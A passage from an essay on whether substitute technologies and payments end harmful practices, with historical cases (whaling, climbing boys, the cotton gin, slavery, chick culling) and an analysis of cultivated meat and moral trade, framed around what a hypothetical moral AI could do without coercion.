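In the early nineteenth century, whalers hunted sperm whales mainly for their oil, much of which people burned in lamps. Then kerosene came on the market, and the Pennsylvania oil boom that began in 1859 made it cheap. *Vanity Fair* printed a cartoon of whales celebrating the boom with a ball. Many people still tell the story this way, as proof that a better product can end a harmful trade without laws.

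York disputes this claim in a 2017 essay, *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales*, which the environmental website Resilience describes in detail. Crews on sailing ships killed about 300,000 sperm whales between 1712 and 1899. In the twentieth century, whalers killed nearly 2.9 million whales of all kinds. Comparing these totals exaggerates the increase, because the first covers only sperm whales. But whalers killed as many sperm whales between 1900 and 1962 as in the previous two centuries, and as many again in the next ten years.

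Fossil fuels made whaling possible on a larger scale. Powered ships could chase blue and fin whales, which were too fast for men in rowing boats. Factory ships processed the carcasses at sea and froze the meat to keep it from spoiling. An observer in 1938 estimated that one such ship could take more whales in a season than the entire American fleet of 1846, which had more than 700 vessels. Demand also grew after chemists learned to harden whale oil into margarine. In the mid-1930s, whale oil made up 37% of British margarine. *Why Oil Didn’t Save the Whales* (Resilience, 2020), by Chris Smaje, a farmer and former social scientist, reports that whalers took about 6,000 blue whales a year around the First World War and nearly 30,000 in the 1930–31 season.

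Messinger and Trembath reply in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours technological solutions to environmental problems. They accept that petroleum led to industrial whaling but argue that substitutes still rescued the whales twice. The first time was in lighting. Coal gas, lard oil and vegetable oils were replacing whale oil, and the catch had been falling for two decades before kerosene arrived. The second was in industrial lubricants. At a trade meeting in 1971, manufacturers reported replacements that matched sperm oil on price and performance, although others there thought that few could match all its qualities. The United States passed its Marine Mammal Protection Act the next year. The International Whaling Commission, which had been trying to limit whaling since 1946 with very little success, agreed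 in 1982 to a ban that began in 1986. Messinger and Trembath conclude that the bans succeeded because substitutes already existed.

That order of events is less clear than they suggest. The United States listed the sperm whale as endangered in 1970, under a law that restricted imports, so by 1971 the lubricant makers had a legal reason to look for replacements. Smaje adds that almost every whale product had substitutes long before 1982. He thinks the shrinking catch and protests by groups such as Greenpeace also contributed to the ban. Some whaling had little to do with demand for any product. In the 1960s Soviet fleets killed most of the humpbacks around Australia and New Zealand to meet the targets in their five-year plans, and a cheaper oil would not have stopped them.

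I think Messinger and Trembath are probably right that the bans would have been much harder to pass and enforce if industry had still needed the oil. York is right about the number of whales killed. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps almost completely, but the whales didn't benefit for long, because the same source of energy made them easier to catch and other industries found new uses for them. Measured by whales killed, petroleum's displacement ratio may well have been negative for a century.

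### Climbing boys and the chimney brush

British chimney sweeps of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries sent boys up narrow flues to scrape out the soot. The boys usually started between the ages of six and eight. Masters hardened the boys' knees and elbows by rubbing them with brine in front of a hot fire. Some boys burned or suffocated, and others later died of a cancer caused by soot.

In 1802 the Society of Arts, now called the RSA, offered a prize for a machine that could clean chimneys in place of climbing boys. The timber merchant George Smart soon won it with the "scandiscope", a brush that a sweep could operate from the fireplace. It was cheap, weighed no more than a musket and worked in all but the most crooked flues.

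At first the campaigners tried to win over the master sweeps by subsidising the machines, giving prizes for the number of flues swept with them, and advertising the masters who used them. Some masters took the money and then deliberately misused the machines to make customers dislike them. By 1809 the campaigners were instead helping newcomers set up in competition. They also encouraged the owners of large houses to buy machines for their servants to use. These methods were all non-coercive, and they seem to have had some success, especially in London.

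The evidence for the machine was already strong when Lauderdale spoke in 1819. In a trial on the 61 chimneys connected with the House of Commons, the machine cleaned only 19 at the first attempt, but the housekeeper insisted on continuing and it eventually cleaned 60. The Lords still rejected the bill, by 37 votes to 20.

Parliament passed restrictions in 1834, and in 1840 it banned anyone under 21 from climbing a chimney to sweep it. The penalty was a fine of up to ten pounds (*Chimney Sweepers and Chimneys Regulation Act, 1840*, Irish Statute Book). In 1853 the reformer Lord Shaftesbury told the Lords that no boys climbed in London (Hansard), but a year later he estimated that 4,000 still climbed in the rest of the country.

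Shaftesbury explained why in another speech, which Hansard dates to June 1864. By then most master sweeps wanted to stop using boys. Sixty of them had met in Manchester some years earlier and declared that machines could clean any chimney built as the law required. But many householders would not pay for the small soot doors that let a brush reach round a bend, and some would not allow a machine in the house at all. One sweep said he had lost work at large houses, including the homes of magistrates, because he would not send boys up. Builders ignored the rules on the shape of flues. Magistrates, who were supposed to enforce the ban, demanded evidence that was nearly impossible to get.

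Shaftesbury was arguing for a new bill, so he had a motive to praise the machine. Still, sweeps were using it on nearly all of London's more than two million chimneys. The share of London's fires that started in flues fell from 11.8% in the decade up to 1842 to 8.6% over the next twenty years, although Lauderdale had predicted more fires.

Another weak law followed in 1864. In 1875 a boy called George Brewster died from the work, and his death led to the Act that finally ended the practice, according to the London Museum's *Chimney sweeps’ soot-stained past*. The Act required every sweep to have a licence and made the police responsible for enforcing the earlier bans. UK Parliament's *Children and chimneys* says the earlier Acts failed mostly because there was no means of enforcing them.

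Boys went on climbing chimneys for about seventy years after Smart invented his brush. The brush was good enough, but householders decided whether to use it, and they had no strong reason to because they did not do the climbing. A decent sweep who stopped using boys on his own would have lost customers to a rival who still had one. A moral AI could have helped by paying for the soot doors, which were cheap. Some householders might then have accepted the brush, but those who thought boys did a better job would have had to be persuaded or compelled by law.

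### How the cotton gin strengthened slavery

In 1794 Eli Whitney patented his version of the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from the seeds. It replaced a great deal of work that enslaved people had done by hand, though Whitney was not trying to replace slavery. He told his father that one worker with a horse could now outdo fifty people using older gins.

The cotton gin increased the demand for slaves, even though it reduced the labour needed to produce each pound of cotton. Suppose that a pound of clean cotton takes two hours of growing and picking and eight hours of removing seeds. A machine that cuts the eight hours to almost nothing reduces the labour per pound by about 80%. Cotton is then much cheaper to produce, so planters can sell more of it. If they sell ten times as much, they need about twice as many hours of labour as before, almost all of them in the fields.

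The hours in this example are invented, but the amount of cotton grown in the United States did double every decade after 1800, according to the National Archives' *Patent for Cotton Gin (1794)*. The number of slave states rose from six in 1790 to 15 in 1860 (the National Archives' *Eli Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin*). Of the 3.2 million people enslaved in 1850, 1.8 million were producing cotton (Lumen Learning's *The Cotton Revolution*).

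Whitney's gin was only partly to blame. New spinning and weaving machines had greatly increased the demand for cotton, and steamboats made it easier to transport. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* finds that American production was already rising fast before 1793 and continued on much the same path afterwards. It estimates that the gin was worth 10 to 25 years of ordinary progress in the amount one worker could clean in a day. Even so, mechanising one step of a harmful process can increase the demand for all the others. A machine that picked cotton would have competed with enslaved workers much more directly, but farmers had no practical one until the twentieth century.

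Most plantations had a cotton gin within five years of its introduction. The chimney brush took seventy years to be widely adopted, although it too was effective and cheap. The gin spread faster because it made money for the people who decided whether to use it.

The case also shows the risk of waiting for a practice to die out. The National Constitution Center notes that some of the men who wrote the American constitution in 1787 may have expected slavery to fade because its crops were no longer profitable. If so, they were relying on a trend that a few inventions soon reversed.

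### Wage labour and the end of slavery

If slavery had a substitute, it was wage labour. Hopster and colleagues discuss a 2010 article by the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who asked why moral arguments against slavery had so little effect for so long. He argues that people give up an entrenched institution only when they can see an available alternative that would not make them much worse off. Opponents of slavery had no good answer to the question of who would do the work until they could point to whole economies that ran on wage labour. Pleasants thinks opponents of factory farming can now make a similar argument, because they can point to people who live well without meat.

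People had worked for wages for many centuries before abolition, so if a visible alternative were enough, slavery should have ended much earlier. Pleasants can reply that a few hired labourers are not a convincing alternative to a whole system, and that only industrial economies provided one. This is plausible, but it makes his claim hard to test, because whenever a practice survived, one can say that its alternative was not yet visible enough.

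The American South makes it harder to argue that the alternative of wage labour would have been enough to end slavery. Southern planters could see wage labour at work in the northern states but did not adopt it, and ending slavery took a war and a constitutional amendment. Historians once argued that slavery had become unprofitable by the time of the Civil War, which would suggest that it might have ended without the war, but scholars have been challenging that view since the 1930s (Econlib gives a short history of the dispute).

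The American cotton industry could manage without slaves. By 1871, six years after the Civil War, the United States was exporting more cotton than in 1859, BNN Bloomberg reports. The economic historian Gavin Wright argues that slavery had held production back. Many former slaves worked as sharecroppers under debts and laws that made it hard to leave, so the recovery is not a pure test of free labour. But it suggests that the planters had exaggerated how much the world's cotton supply depended on slavery.

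The planters themselves, however, had a great deal to lose, because much of their wealth consisted of the people they owned. Pleasants's condition that the alternative must not make people much worse off was met for British voters and northern farmers, who could easily support abolition because they would lose almost nothing by a change to wage labour. It was not met for slaveholders, so governments had to force them to give up slavery or, as Britain did, pay them. The article is titled *Moral Argument is not Enough*, but having an alternative was not enough either. Campaigners still had to persuade the people who would lose little, and those people then had to impose abolition on the slaveholders by law.

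### Egg sexing and male chicks

The egg industry is a recent example. Half the chicks of laying breeds are male. They don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries kill them shortly after they hatch, usually by gassing or shredding. Hatcheries worldwide kill roughly seven billion a year.

Several companies now sell machines that detect the sex of the embryo inside the egg. Some test a drop of fluid from the egg, while others examine the unopened egg with light or a magnetic scan. The hatchery then removes the male eggs well before they would hatch on day 21.

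In Germany, the substitute changed the law almost exactly as Lauderdale had described. In June 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that, under animal protection law, saving money was not by itself a good enough reason to kill the chicks. But it let hatcheries continue temporarily because an alternative would soon be available. Parliament then banned the practice from January 2022. German hatcheries had been killing about 45 million chicks a year. France introduced a ban about a year later, with an exception for some breeds.

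The cost to shoppers is small. If sexing adds three euros to the price of a hen that lays 300 eggs, each egg costs one cent more. But in a country without a ban, a hatchery has little reason to pay for the machines, because the killing is cheap, shoppers never see it, and the machines would raise the hatchery's costs above its rivals'. American hatcheries, which face no national ban, started using the machines only at the end of 2024, for brands that sell eggs at a higher price to people who care how the hens were bred.

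The bans probably also sped up the technology's development, rather than only following it. An inventor who knows that every hatchery in Germany will need a machine by a certain date has a much better market than one who must persuade each hatchery to buy one.

Despite the national ban, German farmers can still buy hens from hatcheries in countries where killing male chicks is legal, unless their customers object. The machines also destroy embryos, so whether they remove the harm depends on when an embryo can first feel pain. German law now forbids killing embryos from the 13th day of incubation, which rules out machines that work that late.

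### When a substitute was enough

Whale oil in lamps is the only one of these cases in which a substitute ended the practice on its own. American lighthouses changed from sperm oil to lard oil in 1862, without any law to protect whales. Buyers wanted a bright light at a reasonable price, did not care what animal or mineral the fuel came from, and kept the money they saved.

A substitute seems most likely to suffice when the people who choose it would prefer it even if they had no moral concerns. The chimney brush and the egg-sexing machine narrowly failed to meet this condition. Each added a small cost, a soot door or an extra cent per egg, and this was enough to deter most people because the benefit went to the boy or the chick. This is encouraging for a moral AI, because better engineering or a modest subsidy might close such a small gap.

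The substitute must also cover all the important uses of the practice. When the use of whale oil as lamp fuel disappeared, whalers found other uses for whales. An AI that invented a perfect replacement for steak would still have to consider leather, pet food and any new product a struggling meat industry might develop. This is one of several open problems for cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells.

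A new technology is more likely to replace a harmful practice if total demand is steady. When people want more of everything, as they did of meat and energy in York's data, a new product can grow for decades without shrinking the old one. It also matters that the new technology doesn't make the old practice cheaper. A reformer in 1794 could have worked out that a faster cotton gin would increase the demand for field labour, and an AI with good economic models should be able to foresee many such effects, though it would probably miss some. Few people who welcomed kerosene lamps in the 1850s, for example, could have predicted factory whaling ships.

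Finally, the people who profit from the practice must be unable to block or sabotage the substitute. The master sweeps discredited the brush for several years, but they were small tradesmen, and newcomers could compete with them. Slaveholders, by contrast, controlled state governments, and no invention could have made abolition painless for them while they counted other people as property. A reformer who wanted to avoid force would have had to offer them something in return.

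## Cultivated meat as a test of the substitute route

Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps, although nobody had designed it to save whales. Cultivated meat is a deliberate attempt to replace a harmful practice, since producing it doesn't require raising and slaughtering an animal for each portion. According to *Meat Is Dead* (Mortazavi, 2026), people slaughtered an estimated 83 billion land animals for meat in 2022, and most of them were chickens. A moral AI that wanted to end this without force would probably start by improving cultivated meat. Companies can already produce it, but they sell very little, and several American states have made selling it a crime. It is also unclear how many people would switch even if it cost and tasted the same as ordinary meat.

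### How producers grow meat, and what it costs

A producer starts with a small sample of animal cells, such as cells from a chicken embryo. It keeps a stock of the ones that multiply well, so it doesn't need a new animal for each batch. It puts some of these cells in a tank, called a bioreactor, with a liquid growth medium that contains sugars, amino acids, fats, vitamins and salts. The cells divide until workers harvest them and shape them into food. The harvested cells are closer to mince than to steak, because steak gets its texture from the way muscle and fat are arranged. Some companies try to grow organised tissue, while others mix the cells with plant protein.

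The growth medium was once the main obstacle. Early versions used expensive ingredients made for the drug industry, often including serum from the blood of unborn calves, which defeated much of the purpose. The Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes the industry, reports that several companies announced medium costs of $0.20 a litre or less in 2025, over 99% lower than a few years before (*2026 State of the Industry report*, 2026). These are the companies' own figures.

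Even at a low price per litre, the medium costs too much if each kilogram of meat needs a lot of it. At 20 litres per kilogram and $0.20 a litre, the medium alone would cost $4 per kilogram, or about $1.80 a pound. Steven Finn, an investor in cultivated seafood, puts the whole cost of ordinary chicken at "a dollar for a pound on a good day" in AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive*. With five litres per kilogram, the medium would cost about 45 cents a pound, which would leave some room for other costs.

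Much of the remaining cost is in the tanks. Most of this equipment was developed by drug makers, who can charge far more per gram than meat producers can. Cells in a tank have no immune system, so a few bacteria can ruin a batch, and keeping everything sterile is expensive. GFI accepts that little reliable public data exists on what equipment and factories cost. Companies disagree about the right tank size. GOOD Meat, the first company to sell cultivated meat, once argued for tanks of 250,000 litres, while the Israeli company Aleph Farms projects that it could make beef for $6.45 a pound in tanks of 5,000 litres. Finn thinks that many smaller tanks are technically easier but probably need more investment for each pound produced.

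Expensive meats are the easiest to compete with on price. BlueNalu, a Californian company, is starting with the fatty belly of bluefin tuna because it expects to match the price from the beginning. A moral AI would want to replace meats in nearly the reverse order. Chicken is among the cheapest meats, yet replacing it would spare far more animals per pound than replacing beef would.

### The industry in late 2026

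In November 2026 Upside Foods began selling a blend of cultivated chicken, soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil to restaurants, offices and universities across California, where the company is based. Upside says the product costs about as much as premium organic chicken and its 20,000-litre tanks can produce more than a million pounds a year (Ataman (2026), in *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*). Americans eat roughly 100 pounds of chicken each per year, so a million pounds would supply about 10,000 people. Upside hopes to reach grocery stores "in the mid term".

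GFI's report earlier in the year named Vow's factory in Sydney as the world's largest for cultivated meat. Vow, which grows quail cells, has 35,000 litres of capacity there, including a 20,000-litre tank. Upside may have matched that capacity since.

Companies can sell cultivated meat in Singapore, the United States and Australia, according to GFI. AgFunderNews also lists Israel and New Zealand as having approved products for people to eat. Britain has approved cultivated meat only for pet food, though sales for human consumption might begin there in 2027 (Species Unite, *Another US state bans cultivated meat*, 2026).

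Investment in cultivated meat has fallen sharply since 2021, when it peaked at $989 million by AgFunder's count. GFI counts $73.9 million in 2025, down from $139 million in 2024. AgFunderNews, whose parent company invests in food technology, instead reports a rise from $55 million to $82.6 million over the same two years. The two probably count different deals, but both 2025 figures are more than 90% below the peak.

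Believer Meats and Meatable, two of the best-funded cultivated meat companies, both closed in December 2025. GFI's report describes "successes and struggles" and "a handful of company closures", which is accurate but understates how bad the year was. AgFunderNews reports a series of high-profile failures and says funding has almost stopped. It also reports real technical progress, though its sources for this are mostly the companies' own executives. Christina Bakker, a meat scientist at South Dakota State University, which doesn't work with any of these companies, told News From The States that most of them were still trying to make the product affordable.

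The closures are weak evidence about whether the technology can work. A company can fail because its investors lost patience, and Upside has since bid $50 million for Believer's factory in North Carolina. But the closures show that a substitute can run out of money long before it is good enough to compete, a problem that a moral AI with its own resources would not have.

### Bans and lawsuits

By March 2026 eight American states had banned cultivated meat (Green Queen's *South Dakota Becomes Eighth US State to Ban Cultivated Meat* (2026)). Florida and Alabama were the first, in 2024, and Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025. South Dakota's ban lasts for five years from July 2026, and sellers who break it risk 30 days in jail and a $500 fine. Governor Larry Rhoden signed the five-year ban a month after vetoing a permanent one. He told lawmakers that he would never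 eat cultivated meat, but that banning a lawful product went against the state's values (Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium*). Italy passed a national ban in 2023.

Upside sued Florida, arguing that federal law on poultry inspection overrides the state's ban. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in March 2026. The federal law stops states from adding their own rules about a poultry company's ingredients, premises or operations, but Judge Brasher (2026), in *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, held that a ban on selling the product is not such a rule. Upside's other claim, which is still before the lower court, relies on a constitutional doctrine meant to stop states from putting up barriers to trade with other states (DTN's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal* (2026)). That claim may be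 stronger, since Florida's politicians spoke openly of the threat to the state's farmers.

Mortazavi thinks that most of these bans exist to protect farmers from competition, but that they also express anxiety about tradition and identity. Scott-Reid (2025) reports in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading, but Some Ranchers Are Speaking Out* that some ranchers don't want this protection and have spoken out against the bans.

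Some of the master sweeps sabotaged the chimney brush by misusing it. Cultivated meat's opponents have gone further by using the criminal law, so the coercion in this dispute has so far come from defenders of conventional meat. The bans were also politically easy to pass. When Florida passed its ban, no company made cultivated meat in the state and hardly anyone there had tasted it, so voters gave up nothing they were used to. If cultivated chicken cost half as much as ordinary chicken, a ban would raise families' food bills, and politicians would find it harder to defend. But farmers would also have much more to lose and would fight harder to keep the ban. American dairy states restricted margarine for similar reasons, and Wisconsin did not lift its ban on yellow margarine until 1967, so bans on a cheaper product may still last a long time.

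### Would most people switch to an equal substitute?

*Price-, Taste-, and Convenience-Competitive Plant-Based Meat Analogues*, a 2026 review by Jacob Peacock in the journal *Appetite*, concluded that the evidence does not support the hypothesis that most people would switch to a substitute that matches meat on price, taste and convenience. The hypothesis follows from an argument made by many supporters of meat substitutes, that people choose food mainly for these three qualities. Peacock was writing about plant-based meat and people's current preferences. Cultivated meat might do better because it consists of animal cells, though Upside's product is partly soy.

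Some of the evidence comes from choice experiments, in which researchers describe several products, give their prices and ask people which they would buy. In ten such experiments, one option was a substitute, usually plant-based, that was supposed to be about as good as meat. The share of people who chose it ranged from 11% to 66% and averaged 37%. A majority chose it in only three experiments.

The spread suggests that wording matters a great deal. Two experiments in Sweden found 11% and 45%, and the one with the lower figure described its product as a "meat-like" burger, which does not clearly promise equal taste. People may not believe such a promise even when it is made. In the only experiment that checked, just 8% of respondents thought that all the burgers would taste the same, so most respondents were not answering the intended question of what they would choose if taste were equal.

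A field experiment avoids some of these problems because people choose food they will actually eat. Malan and colleagues (2022) ran one in a dining hall at the University of California, Los Angeles, where students could have a burrito with steak, vegetables or Impossible, a plant-based ground beef. On one reading of the results, about 22% of the diners who had been choosing steak switched to Impossible. More than half of the students surveyed never tried it. Of those who did, 90% agreed at least somewhat that it was delicious, but only 11% of those who had not tried it expected it to be.

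Restaurant sales are lower still. The plant-based burger made up about 15% of sales at Burger King and 20% at Umami Burger, a smaller American chain.

Price studies have produced inconsistent results. Peacock (2025) notes that in some, cheaper plant-based meat, butter or milk seemed to go with *more* consumption of the animal product. If that effect is real, the displacement ratio in those cases was negative. But it may be a statistical accident, since these studies have to separate the effect of one price from everything else that changes in a shop.

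Supporters of substitutes have two replies. The first is that these products were never equal to meat, so they don't test the hypothesis. When the sales figures were collected, the plant-based Whopper cost 43% more than the ordinary one, and Umami's plant-based burger cost 37% more than its beef burger. The students in Los Angeles were comparing imitation mince with real steak, and many gave unfamiliarity as a reason for not trying it. A product that wins 15% of sales at a 43% premium might well win much more if it cost the same as meat. These criticisms are fair, but they weaken the evidence against the hypothesis without supporting it, because nobody has yet sold a substitute that is equal in every respect and counted how many people bought it.

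The other reply is that equal price and taste are necessary but not sufficient. Its proponents say that hardly anyone ever expected people to switch automatically, and that familiarity, marketing and trust are also needed. Surveys support the claim that price and taste are necessary. In a survey of four European countries cited by GFI, 59% of people said they would not buy cultivated meat if it cost more than ordinary meat, and 48% would eat it only if it had the same taste and structure. But "not sufficient" covers a huge range. Equal price and taste might achieve 90% of the switch, which would make the original hypothesis nearly right, or only 5%, which would mean that engineers are working on a small part of the problem.

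The best evidence on this point comes from a study at the National University of Singapore. Researchers served people ordinary chicken nuggets but told some of them that the chicken was cultivated and others that it was plant-based. Because the nuggets were all the same, any difference in acceptance had to come from what people believed they were eating. People accepted the "cultivated" nuggets less readily than the "plant-based" ones or those presented as ordinary chicken. But after an explanation of cultivated meat's benefits, acceptance rose to about the level of ordinary chicken, according to GFI.

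This suggests that some people will resist the idea of cultivated meat even if it is physically identical to conventional meat, but not very strongly. However, people's willingness to eat one nugget in a study does not show that they would change what they buy every week. In an Australian survey, 69% said they would not be willing to eat cultivated meat regularly. In GFI's own poll, only 19% of Americans said they were likely to buy it, and another 25% said they were "somewhat" likely. Most of these people had never tasted it, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would do after it had been on sale for ten years.

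If an equal substitute took 37% of the market, the average from the choice experiments, and reduced the killing of every species by the same proportion, people would kill about 31 billion fewer land animals each year. That would be an enormous success, but they would still kill 52 billion a year.

### What a very capable AI could and could not engineer

An AI that was much better than people at biology could probably solve most of the problems with the product itself. It could find cells that grow faster and at higher density, so that each kilogram needed less medium and fewer tanks. Testing a process in a large tank is slow and expensive, so a good model of how cells behave would save years. Patricia Bubner of Fork & Good, which grows pork and beef, thinks such models matter more than the hardware, and says that a 200-litre beef run at her previous company, Orbillion, matched the predictions.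 Taste and texture also look like technical problems. There is no obvious physical reason why cultivated chicken must cost more than farmed chicken, since a bird uses part of its feed to keep warm and grow feathers.

Building the factories would take longer. The world produces roughly 360 million tonnes of meat a year, and replacing all of it would take some 800,000 operations of the size Upside describes, each producing a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year. A better process might need far fewer, but they would still take time to build, and animals would go on dying in the meantime.

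A capable AI would also have to choose carefully what to sell. Fork & Good supplies cultivated cells as an ingredient for ordinary minced meat products and says they can replace several additives. Its chief executive, Niya Gupta, thinks the cells appeal to manufacturers mainly as protection against shocks such as animal disease, rather than as a way to stop using ordinary meat, and that they could double a struggling firm's profits. If the cells replace additives instead of meat, they will spare few animals and might even keep some unprofitable meat plants open. A technology that looks like a substitute could make the old practice more profitable, as the cotton gin did for slavery.

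Legislators could still ban cultivated meat even if it were a perfect substitute. An AI that sold it illegally in Florida would not be coercing anyone, since it would threaten nobody, but it would be overruling a decision that Floridians made through their elected government. If it did that whenever it knew better, it would be claiming the authority that Las Casas refused to give to the more intelligent. It could reasonably argue against the ban in public or challenge it in court, as Upside has. It could also sell enough cultivated meat elsewhere, at lower prices, that Floridians began to question the ban.

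Some people also want meat to come from an animal. A hunter may value the kill, and a family that has raised cattle for generations may see the work as part of who they are. To them, an identical steak from a tank lacks the thing they care about, just as Yudkowsky's aliens had no use for a way to avoid killing their children. The Singapore experiment suggests that most shoppers are more flexible. If so, those who insist on a slaughtered animal might be a small minority, although even 2% of today's slaughter would be more than 1.6 billion animals a year.

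Farmers and slaughterhouse workers would lose their living, and a better substitute would make this happen faster. Some could move to the new industry, but its tanks do not need pasture and can stand in a city, so many of the new jobs would be elsewhere. Improving the product cannot solve this problem. The AI would have to pay these people or find them other work, and it would be wise to do so early, because they are also the most likely to demand bans on cultivated meat.

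### Whether attitudes to animals would follow

Even if all this succeeds and everyone eats cultivated meat because it is cheaper, people's views about animals might not change. They would have stopped killing chickens only because they preferred a substitute, and they could start again if that preference changed. A contaminated batch that poisoned thousands of people might be enough to send customers back to farms. Unchanged attitudes would also leave animals unprotected in other areas, such as leather, sport and laboratory testing, and the AI would have to invent a substitute for each. And people who see nothing wrong with killing a pig would have no reason to object if someone found a profitable new use for pigs.

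The reply is that attitudes may change once people no longer depend on the practice. Someone who eats chicken every day has a strong motive not to think about how chickens die. Once they stop eating it, they lose nothing by admitting that the killing was wrong. Pleasants argues similarly that moral criticism of slavery had little effect until people could see another way to get the work done.

There is some evidence that the moral concern already exists. In an American survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies social movements, 47% of people said they supported a ban on factory farms and 45% a ban on slaughterhouses. Most of these supporters presumably ate meat, and few would vote for a ban today. Many may not have thought about what a ban would mean for their own meals. Still, these are unusually large shares of people to support banning an industry they pay for, and a good substitute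 would make it much easier for them to act on their concern.

The history of whaling also fits the reply, since the international ban came after most of the substitutes were available. This doesn't prove that the substitutes changed anyone's mind, because the environmental movement was growing at the same time for other reasons.

Whether cultivated meat has the same effect may depend on how companies sell it. GFI found that Americans respond well to the explanation that cultivated meat does not require killing animals. A company that advertises this tells its customers, every time they shop, that something is wrong with meat from slaughtered animals. But many executives who spoke to AgFunderNews stressed secure supply and predictable prices instead, partly because their customers are food manufacturers. People who switch for those reasons may never hear the moral argument.

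The practice would be slow to return in any case. Once farmers had sold their sheds and let their flocks die out, rebuilding the industry would take years and a lot of money, and investors would hesitate if the substitute might recover in the meantime. The risk of a return is greatest midway through the change, when half the farms are still running and can expand quickly. Near the end, when few people depended on slaughter, a legislature could ban it with little opposition, as Germany banned the killing of male chicks once a machine offered an alternative. Such a law would coerce very few people. It would also protect the animals if the tanks failed, for as long as voters cared enough to keep it.

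## Paying people to stop

Cheap cultivated chicken would put chicken farmers out of business, and a moral AI could compensate them for the loss. It could also pay farmers to stop before the substitute was ready, or pay anyone who gave up eating chicken. Payments could start working almost at once because they don't depend on new technology or on changing anyone's moral views. But the money would go to the people who seem to deserve it least, and they might return to the practice when the payments ended.

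### What a payment has to do

Suppose a farmer earns $100 a year by trapping songbirds. He will probably refuse $90 to stop and accept $110. But he could also take the $110 and carry on trapping. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, and those caught lose only the payment, cheating earns him $100 from the birds plus an average of $55 from the payment, or $155 in total. He earns as much by stopping as by cheating only when the payment reaches $200. In general, the payment must be at least the gain from the wrong divided by the chance of getting caught. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the farmer needs $1,000. Many people are more honest than this, but paying people to stop conduct that nobody can check is still very expensive.

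A payment achieves nothing if the recipient would have stopped anyway. If the AI pays $200 to each of 100 farmers, and only 25 of them would otherwise have trapped birds that year, it spends $800 for each farmer it stops. Payments do harm if they lead people who have never trapped birds to start so that they can collect money for stopping.

### Moral trade

A payment can be small when the wrongdoer gains little from the wrong. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) suggests that this is often so because many acts that some people find terrible, such as buying meat from badly treated animals, benefit the people who do them only slightly. A moral trade is an exchange made possible by differences in people's moral views, in which each side gives up something to get something it cares about more.

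In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries mostly about animals, while Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian.

Invented figures show how both can gain. Suppose Victoria earns $60,000, so she now gives $600 a year, which is $500 more than she gave before. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but he would pay $200 a year to avoid the nuisance of giving up meat. He values the extra $500 for the poor at its full amount, so he gains $300 by his own standards. Victoria would have paid up to $1,500 a year for another person to give up meat. She pays $500, but she also cares a little about poverty and counts $100 of that as a benefit, so she gains $1,100. Any extra donation between $200 and $1,875 would leave them both better off.

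Even direct opponents can trade. If one person is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against it, they can agree to give the money to a charity they both like instead. Victoria could also pay people to become vegetarians. Ord counts this as moral trade too, although the people she pays gain only money.

The main practical obstacle is trust, because Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats to check that he is keeping his promise. Ord suggests that both sides could put money in escrow with a third party, and whoever cheated would forfeit their deposit. If the bird trapper put down $800, a payment of $200 would keep him honest even if inspectors caught only one cheat in ten. However, a poor farmer may not have $800.

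It is harder for Victoria to know that Paul wasn't going to become a vegetarian anyway, or for Paul to know that she wasn't about to give more. Paul himself may not know whether he would have become a vegetarian. Ord thinks contract law can't solve this problem, and that longer deals make it worse, because nobody can say what Paul would have been eating in ten years' time without the deal. The problem is smallest in short deals between friends who can trust each other's word.

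People would also have to trust the AI to pay. Ord notes that such a promise is especially hard to trust when it comes from someone who judges acts only by their consequences. Once Paul has gone a year without meat, such a person might do more good by spending the money elsewhere, if nobody would find out. An AI that wanted people to accept its offers would need to keep its promises even then, or give the money to a third party in advance.

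### Forest owners in Uganda

A payer dealing with many people can estimate what would have happened without payment by leaving some of them out at random. *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial that did this in western Uganda, where landowners were cutting down their forests for timber, charcoal and farmland. The researchers chose 60 of 121 villages by public lottery. In those villages, a conservation charity offered owners $28 a year for each hectare of forest they left standing, and spot-checked for fresh cutting. The average owner had two hectares and could earn $56 a year, about 16% of the median household's income.

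Satellite images showed that tree cover fell by 9.1% in the villages without the offer and by 4.2% in the villages with it. The researchers found no sign that owners were cutting trees on nearby land instead, though they could not rule out extra cutting elsewhere in the country.

Only 32% of the eligible owners joined. Without the scheme, they would probably have cut slightly more trees than the typical owner. If they had instead been the owners who would have cut the fewest trees anyway, the scheme would have saved no forest, even though the charity judged that 88% of them kept the agreement. Most of the owners who did not join had not heard of the scheme or did not know what it was. Some feared that it was a trick to take their land, and a powerful AI offering money to strangers should expect the same suspicion.

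The payments lasted two years. The World Bank's *Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation* (2018) used satellite images from December 2016, three years after the payments ended. Owners had gone back to cutting at close to the usual rate, but they had not cut extra trees to catch up, so their villages still had more trees than the other villages. A smaller study of the same programme, *Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation*, found the same pattern after four years.

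The money therefore bought a delay, which can be worth a great deal. If the visitor pays the farmers to skip two sacrifices and they start again in the third year, two children who would have died are alive. The delay would be worthless only if the farmers then killed extra children to catch up.

### Therapy and cash in Liberia

Satellite photographs can show whether a forest has been cut down, but nobody can watch every violent man every evening. If the AI paid a man for each week he hit nobody, he would have a reason to frighten his wife into silence.

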